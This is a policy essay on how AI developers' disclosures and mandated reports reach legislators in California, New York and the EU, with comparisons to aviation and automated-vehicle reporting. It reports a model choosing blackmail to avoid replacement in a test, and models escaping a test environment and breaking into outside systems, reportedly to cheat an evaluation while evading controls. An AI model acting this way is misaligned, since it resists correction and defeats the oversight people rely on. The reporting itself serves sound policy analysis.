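In its 186-page August report, Anthropic assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk and rated none above "low". One is misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR staff reviewed the report's misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July.

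The independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the next large gain in capability could make the rating out of date, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed as good as they are now. A legislator who heard only that independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic might instead conclude that the safeguards were working.

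The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published report therefore left out evidence directly relevant to whether anyone would notice a model misbehaving.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

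### How a blackmail test reached Sacramento

Officials can also misunderstand a result that a company has reported accurately. California committee staff, for example, retold the blackmail test from the Claude Opus 4 system card in two sentences.

| | Anthropic's system card | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A fictional company, with emails about the model's replacement and an engineer's affair | An experiment that disclosed the replacement and the affair to the model |
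| Instructions | Consider the long-term consequences of actions for its goals | Not mentioned |
| Available choices | Blackmail or accept replacement, by design | Not mentioned |
| Preferred behaviour | Ethical appeals, such as emails to decision-makers | Not mentioned |
| Frequency | 84% of runs, even when the replacement was said to share the model's values | Not mentioned |
| Meaning | No major new risk from the model's misaligned behaviour overall | "Substantial concerns", though experts disagree |

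The staff took the behaviour from the card, citing the page, and acknowledged that it had occurred in a research setting. But a reader of the analysis would not know that Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could improve its chances of survival only by blackmail. The model had also been told to think about its long-term goals. The test shows what the model would do when cornered, but is much weaker evidence that it would resort to blackmail unprompted.

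The summary also left out the main reason to worry. A threat in 84% of runs is a high rate for any behaviour a company has trained a model to avoid, and Anthropic reported that earlier models had blackmailed people less often. Staff therefore left legislators without the best arguments for either taking the test seriously or treating it with caution.

These details could matter to rule-makers. If a model resorts to blackmail only when its instructions and surroundings push it to, a legislature might regulate what instructions companies give their models and which emails the models can read. If it did so spontaneously in ordinary work, the case for keeping it off the market would be stronger. Anthropic bears a little of the blame, because it put the crucial qualification in the last sentence of the passage.

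### Do companies disclose in order to shape the rules?

A more cynical argument is that officials should distrust even accurate disclosures, because companies use them to influence regulation and can do so by choosing which subjects to cover. The company cards cited in the California report dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control. If a company doesn't measure a harm, officials who depend on its cards may never hear of it. The poor scores for child safety in the *AI Transparency Atlas* suggest this is a real problem.

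Companies can also turn their own practices into law. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it formalised practices the company already followed. Dario Amodei has since written that the company played "a key role" in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic was leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law at all, given how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

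The last accusation is that companies exaggerate. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model, although AISI's tests largely confirmed Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Companies have at least as much reason to play down a danger. Calvin pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude broke into outsiders' systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this claim, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. Because reassuring claims can also be wrong, officials cannot correct for bias just by discounting alarming ones.

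Many disclosures have also been bad for the company that made them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software meant to catch misuse related to chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other alarming admissions that the company did not have to make, including that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic gains something from these admissions because a reputation for candour is valuable to it, but they also make the company look bad and gave its critics most of their material.

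The histories of tobacco and oil in the California report suggest that concealment is a greater danger than self-serving disclosure. Tobacco companies' own research linked smoking to cancer and addiction while the companies publicly denied both links. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company spent years casting doubt on climate science. Legislators would have been far better off with even a self-serving account of those internal findings. If legislators now treated every disclosure as lobbying, AI companies would have one more reason to stop publishing.

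Besides keeping quiet, tobacco companies paid for research for decades, which helped them present the link between smoking and cancer as an open question. Publishing more would not have solved the problem as long as outsiders had no right to see what the companies had left out.

### What independent checking adds

Preparing for outside review can make a company's own account more complete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It identified the fourth in August, because staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

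Reviewers have also found gaps in companies' arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. Without METR, readers would have had no sign of the gap in the reasoning behind the report's confident conclusion.

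But METR works on terms that no financial auditor would accept. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) published in September, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before it went into the system card, though METR approved the final text. By November, METR had better terms for its larger assessment. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

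Rule-makers would gain most from a checker who can see unpublished results, choose some of the tests, and tell an authority when a public statement is misleading. AISI comes closer to this than METR because it is part of a government and publishes its own findings, although it still depends on developers for early access to models. California's legislators removed the yearly audits that might have given the state a similar checker.

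Such a checker would not have helped with the blackmail test, because the system card described it correctly. In that case, staff needed someone who knew the experiment to read two sentences of their draft.

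## What happens to the reports that AI developers must now file?

California's legislators cut yearly audits from SB 53 but still required developers to report to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU asks for longer documents than any American state does. Officials can now receive accounts of AI risk that the public never sees. Whether those accounts lead to better rules depends on who has to read them and what that person can do in response.

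### Where California's documents go

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer publishes its model transparency report on its own website. It sends two other kinds of document to the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and both are exempt from public records requests.

| Document | Recipient | Must an official review it? | Path to the Legislature |
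|---|---|---|---|
| Model transparency report | The public | No | Anyone can read it or bring it up |
| Summary of risk from models in internal use | Cal OES, in confidence | No stated duty | None stated |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES, in confidence | Yes | Cal OES or the Attorney General may forward it; yearly totals |

The transparency report is the easiest of these to get, but no official has the job of reading it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it covers a model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

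An episode in September 2026 went much as ARI had predicted. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its new Astra models, including on loss of control, despite committing to do so. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the group is right, an outsider noticed the gap and a magazine publicized it. As with Snap's data protection impact assessments, the allegation concerned the company's paperwork rather than what its models can do.

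The summaries of internal-use risk may be the most valuable of the three, because companies often use a model themselves before they sell it, and some never sell their strongest ones. A large developer sends a summary every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the state, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but it requires review only of incident reports. It allows incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to be forwarded to legislators, but not the summaries, and the yearly report to the Legislature covers only incidents. If a summary described a serious danger, Cal OES could therefore file it and do nothing more without breaking the law.

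Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES. Members of the public can also report incidents, though Cal OES may ignore those reports.

The statute requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer does not have to say which safeguard failed or what it has changed since, which someone trying to prevent the next incident would want to know. Cal OES could presumably ask for both on its form.

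Cal OES also has very little power to act on a pattern in the reports. The only rule it can make under this part of the law is one accepting a federal reporting requirement in place of California's, if the federal requirement is at least about as strict. An official who read ten reports of the same failure could send them to the governor or the Legislature, but could not require developers to fix it.

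### The hack that fell outside the law

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, explains that lawmakers who write rules too early may entrench bad policy, while those who write them too late leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that government bodies can check and lawmakers can use when writing later laws. By that standard, a serious incident in the law's first year should have been its best chance to prove useful.

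In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

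None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

This is mostly because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* had criticised that limit as a high bar for employees who wanted to speak up. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a company and reading its data does not meet either test.

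OpenAI's incident comes closer to qualifying under the category that covers a model deceiving its own developer. Its agents had evaded the company's controls, and the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" would not clearly apply to an ordinary evaluation that went wrong. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, so both the company and the state could conclude that an incident doesn't qualify.

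The Legislature partly caused this gap when its September 2025 amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm, which removed many near misses from the reports. Near misses are often more useful to rule-makers than disasters because they reveal the same weaknesses with less harm.

Even under a wider definition, the 15 days would start only when a developer discovers an incident. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so the reporting duty depends on how well they monitor their systems.

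OpenAI drew the same conclusion, at least in public. On 21 August the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. Its proposed wording covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover an agent that escapes and uses someone else's computers without taking confidential information, which the state alleges also happened.

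Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the request could hold back OpenAI's competitors, because large companies can more easily afford monitoring. This is plausible, and OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair. But the law does have a gap, even if closing it would benefit OpenAI.

### What reached the governor

On 18 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its recitals refer to "revelations" about AI agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. They also cite individuals' apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and the calls from company leaders for a slower pace and stricter rules. They mention no report filed under SB 53.

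Newsom gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. He asked it to consider four ideas:

- independent verifiers working inside the laboratories of large developers
- independent checks on the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that the law already requires
- a "kill switch" for frontier models
- a wider definition of critical safety incident, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers"

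The order meets the third grade, "cited as a reason". Companies' own disclosures supplied a large part of the "revelations", and the fourth request makes little sense without them. This is one of the better cases of disclosure influencing a rule, and it bypassed the reporting system California had built for the purpose. However, the order places no new duty on developers, and the attack might well have become public anyway, since Hugging Face knew about it before OpenAI did.

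Other pressures also had an effect. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, describes growing public alarm after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. It also notes that two years earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill switch and outside audits, and that he is likely to run for president in 2028.

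The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they go well beyond better reporting. The state would set minimum standards for all AI developers, instead of holding companies mainly to their own standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit how much AI can be used to design its own successors.

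The confidential filings may have had some influence here. The agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES, whose staff hold the incident reports and the internal-use summaries and could have told the agency about anything alarming in them. But the governor's announcement attributes the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests, and to worries about AI that builds better AI. It cites no filing. The grade for the filed reports is "no trace", but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, because the law keeps them secret. The proposals would bind no one unless the Legislature passed them.

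Attorney General Rob Bonta instead subpoenaed OpenAI in September, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports, and sued the company in November. The caption of his complaint names the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. A subpoena can also get much more information from a company than a "short and plain statement".

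### The first yearly reports

SB 53 calls for three yearly reports to the Legislature, all starting in January 2027. Cal OES will report on incidents, the Attorney General on whistleblowers' complaints, and the Department of Technology on whether the law still covers the right companies. None had appeared by early December. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a public tracker, lists the Department of Technology's report as due on 1 January and shows nothing filed.

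The incident report will contain only anonymised and combined information about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, the first report to legislators could leave out the best-known incident of 2026. Incidents are also hard to anonymise when only a few companies train frontier models, so Cal OES may have to describe them too vaguely for anyone to draft a rule from the report.

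The Department of Technology has the only standing duty to suggest changes to the law. It must "assess recent evidence and developments" and recommend whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets out the five things it has to take into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance
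2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them
4. how complicated it is to work out who is covered
5. whether outsiders can verify the answer

This list does not include the reports that developers file with the state. The department could still count them as "recent evidence", and Cal OES may forward incident reports to other state agencies, but neither is required to.

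The California Department of Technology's request for evidence made this less likely. The department took public comments through an online form and told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. It accepted only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anyone with a safety incident to report had to follow a link to Cal OES instead.

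Filed reports might not help much with these three definitions anyway. They come mainly from companies already above the law's computing threshold, so they cannot settle Newsom's earlier worry about smaller models. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The filings could do most to improve the definition of a critical safety incident, but the department has no duty to review that definition.

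Even a good recommendation would only be advice, since the Legislature would have to adopt any change, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* points out.

In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last, and write that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also want the state to decide early how it will sort the incident reports it receives, because its first choices will shape its practice for years. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined Cal OES, which may do as much to get the advice read as its publication, though other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

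### New York's new office, and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's text closely, but it creates an office to run the reporting system inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can issue regulations to carry out the Act and must publish a yearly report. If its staff noticed a problem in a company's filings, the office could therefore change the reporting requirements, within the limits of the Act, without waiting for a new statute.

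New York's AI oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is very small for now. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). It opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law a week after the portal opened. The Act also takes effect on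 1 January 2027, so DIGIT has had no mandatory reports to learn from.

New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline may have limited effect if the state has also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, because companies would then have to report only events that almost never happen. DIGIT could write regulations that require more reporting, if the Act allows it.

In September, Governor Hochul said that New York could also require safeguards such as a kill switch. Her remark came in the same month as Newsom's order and after the same series of incidents, which is further evidence that public disclosures influence governors faster than filings do.

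Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and points to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

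AEI's argument is good only if somebody revises the rules as evidence comes in. Otherwise, a state chooses light rules because the technology is changing quickly, then fails to update them as it changes.

As more states pass similar laws, comparing reports could become easier. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California officials could then see whether a company had given New York a fuller account of the same event. More officials could read each report, but the proposal would not require any of them to respond.

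### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that threshold. Article 55 also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

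Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it some other way, so the code works much like a binding rule for those that sign.

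The main document under the code is the Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories give it to the AI Office by the time they put a model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim version. They may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires them to. They must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

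Some of the contents seem designed for a sceptical reader. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. California's committee staff would have found it much harder to overlook how Anthropic had arranged its blackmail test if they had had the instructions and several full transcripts.

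The code also has a more useful definition of a serious incident than SB 53. Its deadlines depend on the kind of harm:

| Incident involving the model | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

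A cyberattack counts here even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would easily qualify. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers an experimental model that the company has never sold in the EU.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to deal with systemic risks. System cards may therefore remain the main source of information for everyone outside the Commission.

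### How a European filing could change a rule

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to one company at a time. The Commission also has several ways to change the rules for everyone, some much harder than others.

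The European Commission can change its guidelines most easily, because doing so needs no vote in the European Parliament. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, for example who counts as the provider of a model that another company has modified.

The code is also fairly easy to change. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office and the board of national representatives must monitor whether signatories are achieving the code's aims. The AI Office must also encourage and facilitate revisions "as appropriate". If 20 Model Reports used an unreliable test for the same danger, the AI Office could ask for a better one in the next version. The companies would then have to sign that version, so they have some influence over how demanding it is.

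The Commission can also use delegated acts to change parts of the AI Act itself, including the threshold of 10^25 operations, the criteria for designating smaller models as risky, and the lists of technical documentation that developers must keep. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. California's Department of Technology can only advise on the state's equivalent threshold.

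Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. An alert can lead the Commission to investigate a model or designate it as having systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't have to do either, and an alert concerns a particular model rather than the wording of a rule.

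The slowest option is to amend the rest of the Act, which requires votes by both Parliament and the Council. Article 112 schedules an evaluation of the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and a report on the whole Act by August 2029. It requires particular attention to the resources of national authorities, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. Like the five considerations in California, this list doesn't include what developers have reported about their models. The Commission must take account of findings from "other relevant bodies or sources", a phrase broad enough to cover Model Reports, though it doesn't name them.

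So far, no published revision of the rules can be traced to a Model Report. The code and the Commission's first guidelines on general-purpose models both date from July 2025, before any signatory had to file a report. The ban on "nudification" systems, added to the Act in 2026, followed the Grok scandal, not a developer's filing. The grade is again "no trace". It is too early to fault the AI Office for this, because it had been able to enforce the duties for only four months, and its staff may have learned things they cannot publish.

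### Who reads, who responds and who can change the text

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must read the filings | Cal OES, for developers' incident reports only | DIGIT, which oversees incident reporting from January 2027 | The AI Office, as part of its duty to monitor the code |
| Who must respond | Nobody; Cal OES sends the Legislature yearly totals | Nobody has to revise a rule; DIGIT must publish a yearly report | Nobody has to revise a rule; the Commission may investigate, and must evaluate the Act by 2029 |
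| Who can change the text | The Legislature | DIGIT, by regulation within the Act; otherwise the Legislature | The Commission, for guidelines and delegated acts; the AI Office with signatories, for the code; Parliament and the Council, for the rest |

The EU comes closest to having a complete path from reports to rules, because the officials who receive the Model Reports also help revise the code and the guidelines. An official who finds the same weakness in several reports can suggest a change to a colleague. In California, a Cal OES official who noticed a pattern would have to persuade the governor or the Legislature to act, probably without showing them much of the evidence. New York's arrangement is closer to the EU's, provided that DIGIT hires enough people who can understand the reports it receives.

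Combining these jobs makes it harder for outsiders to check why the code changed. If the AI Office tightens the code because of something in a confidential report, companies and the public will see the new requirement but not the reason for it. A company that disagrees can't examine the evidence, and a critic who suspects that the office gave in to lobbying can't rule it out. Publishing an anonymised account of what the reports showed with each revision would solve much of this problem, but neither the AI Act nor the code requires it.

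All three systems also leave it to officials' discretion whether developers' filings lead to a rule change. Cal OES must review an incident report but need not conclude anything from it. The Commission must evaluate the Act but need not consult the Model Reports when it does. No official in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels has a deadline for deciding whether the filings call for a different rule, whereas Snap's regulator had a statutory deadline for giving advice once a company consulted it.

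## How have other fields turned company reports into new rules?

Drug companies have had to report harmful side effects to the US government since the 1960s, and American pilots have been sending it confidential accounts of near misses since 1976. Officials in both fields had to decide who reads the reports and what that person does next. California, New York and the EU have largely left those questions open for AI. Reports on automated vehicles and on the Canadian government's algorithms are newer and closer to AI disclosures. Rules or official warnings changed in all four fields, though the reports were often only part of the cause.

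### Aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report a hazard or a near miss, including one they caused, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. The FAA asked NASA to do this because its own "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA also gives people who file reports some protection against fines and action on their licences.

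NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter. Specialists in each branch of aviation read the reports and remove anything that could identify the sender. If a report points to a wider hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that could fix it. They have sent a little over 8,000 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. But NASA describes the recipients only as people who "may take action", so an alert may not lead to any change.

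The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, so it sees far fewer events, and it cannot make rules. But the Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary to reply to each one in writing within 90 days, adopting it in full, adopting it in part or refusing it. The reply must include a proposed timetable for an acceptance and reasons for a refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The Secretary also reports to Congress on the recommendations, and the U.S. Code gives the NTSB 90 days to send Congress its comments on that report, so the committees that oversee the department can see when a Secretary ignores the board.

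Accident investigations can lead to new rules quickly. In 1992 and 1993, two business jets crashed after flying into the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, killing 13 people. The NTSB made its recommendations in February 1994, and by that July the FAA had increased the distance controllers must keep behind a 757.

An NTSB recommendation can also go decades without producing a rule, because the deadline applies only to responding to it. In 1970, the NTSB, which also covers railways, first called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

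### Automated vehicles: the federal crash order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order went to 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

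The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they must also file monthly reports on lesser crashes, including any likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. Companies must report a crash even if they learned of it from a newspaper and have not confirmed the facts. Failure to report can cost $27,874 a day for each violation.

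Because the threshold is so low, NHTSA gets enough reports to compare. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Few of the crashes reported since 2021 were serious; 218 involved injuries, mostly minor, and two people died.

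NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to follow up and to identify possible safety defects. It can then investigate the company and require a recall. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes several recalls of automated vehicles that followed investigations, for problems such as faulty software and braking. However, a recall repairs one company's product and does not change the rules.

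The rules have changed slowly, and for reasons other than crash reports. Between 2018 and March 2026, NHTSA began eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles and finished one. That rule covers passenger protection in vehicles without ordinary controls, and NHTSA proposed it before the crash-reporting order existed. In its March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes new proposals on lights, windscreen wipers and gear selection, all meant to adapt old standards to vehicles without human drivers. The agency does not attribute any of them to crash reports.

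In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their vehicles for evaluation and supply information to help the agency write safety standards. NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The nearest equivalent to a system card is the voluntary safety self-assessment, in which a company describes its own precautions. The Congressional Research Service counts 33 companies that have provided one since 2017, and 24 of the assessments are public. The published summaries of the eleven rulemakings do not mention these assessments as a basis for any rule.

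NHTSA did use what it learned from the reports to revise the reporting order. It extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's own follow-up "often did not occur for several days", and that companies usually contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. The agency also stopped asking several companies for reports on the same crash, because the duplicates added little and sometimes confused its staff. It estimates that the changes helped cut the yearly burden on companies from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

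This meets the fourth grade, "text demonstrably altered", because the agency cites its experience with the reports as the reason for the new wording. But the reports changed a rule about reporting, as platform transparency reports did. A critic might say that NHTSA could have hired enough people to read the reports within a day. The order also lapses after three years unless the agency renews it. A proposal to put most of it into a permanent regulation was still only an item on the department's agenda when the law firm Sidley reviewed it.

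### Automated vehicles: what California's regulator learned

California offers better evidence of how reports affect rules, because its agencies publish their reasons for each change to a regulation. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated vehicles, adopted a large revision on 28 April 2026.

Since 2014, the California DMV had required companies testing self-driving vehicles to report collisions and "disengagements", occasions when the automated system switched off or the test driver took over. The last annual reports covered more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026). In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department still considered disengagements worth collecting and proposed that companies report them monthly, in standard categories.

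A year later the California DMV dropped disengagement reports altogether. The department wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had to count precautionary and routine takeovers along with dangerous ones, so a cautious test driver could make a company look worse than a reckless one would. Companies must now report only takeovers that respond to a system failure. Commenters had asked for this measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine events, so the department may have been responding to them as much as to its own files. The objection was still sound, and the rule took twelve years to change.

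The reports also left out the problem that most annoyed San Francisco. In 2021 driverless cars began stopping in traffic and staying there, sometimes in front of emergency vehicles. Companies did not have to report these stoppages to the DMV, which knew of them only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In January 2023 the city's transport authority, which had collected 911 calls about the stoppages, wrote to another state regulator.

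The DMV cites outside reports of stopped vehicles and the federal investigation as background to its new requirement to report "immobilizations". The regulator clearly changed this rule in response to evidence, but the evidence came from outside the companies' filings. Companies must also report whether several of their vehicles stopped at once, which was not in the April 2025 proposal. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's robotaxis to stop for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The power cut happened between two rounds of amendments, so it may have prompted the addition, but the addition could equally have been made in the earlier round.

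Cruise also exposed a gap in the DMV's powers. Until this year the department could suspend or revoke a permit but could not impose a milder penalty. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet. The company lost its permit after claims that it had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. The new regulations let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, hours or area, much as it had done by agreement with Cruise.

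They also let the department require a company to give details of a serious incident within 72 hours, or 24 if necessary. A company that does not answer can lose its permit. A first report often has too little detail to explain what went wrong, and in Cruise's case officials had reason to doubt what the company had shown them.

### Medicines

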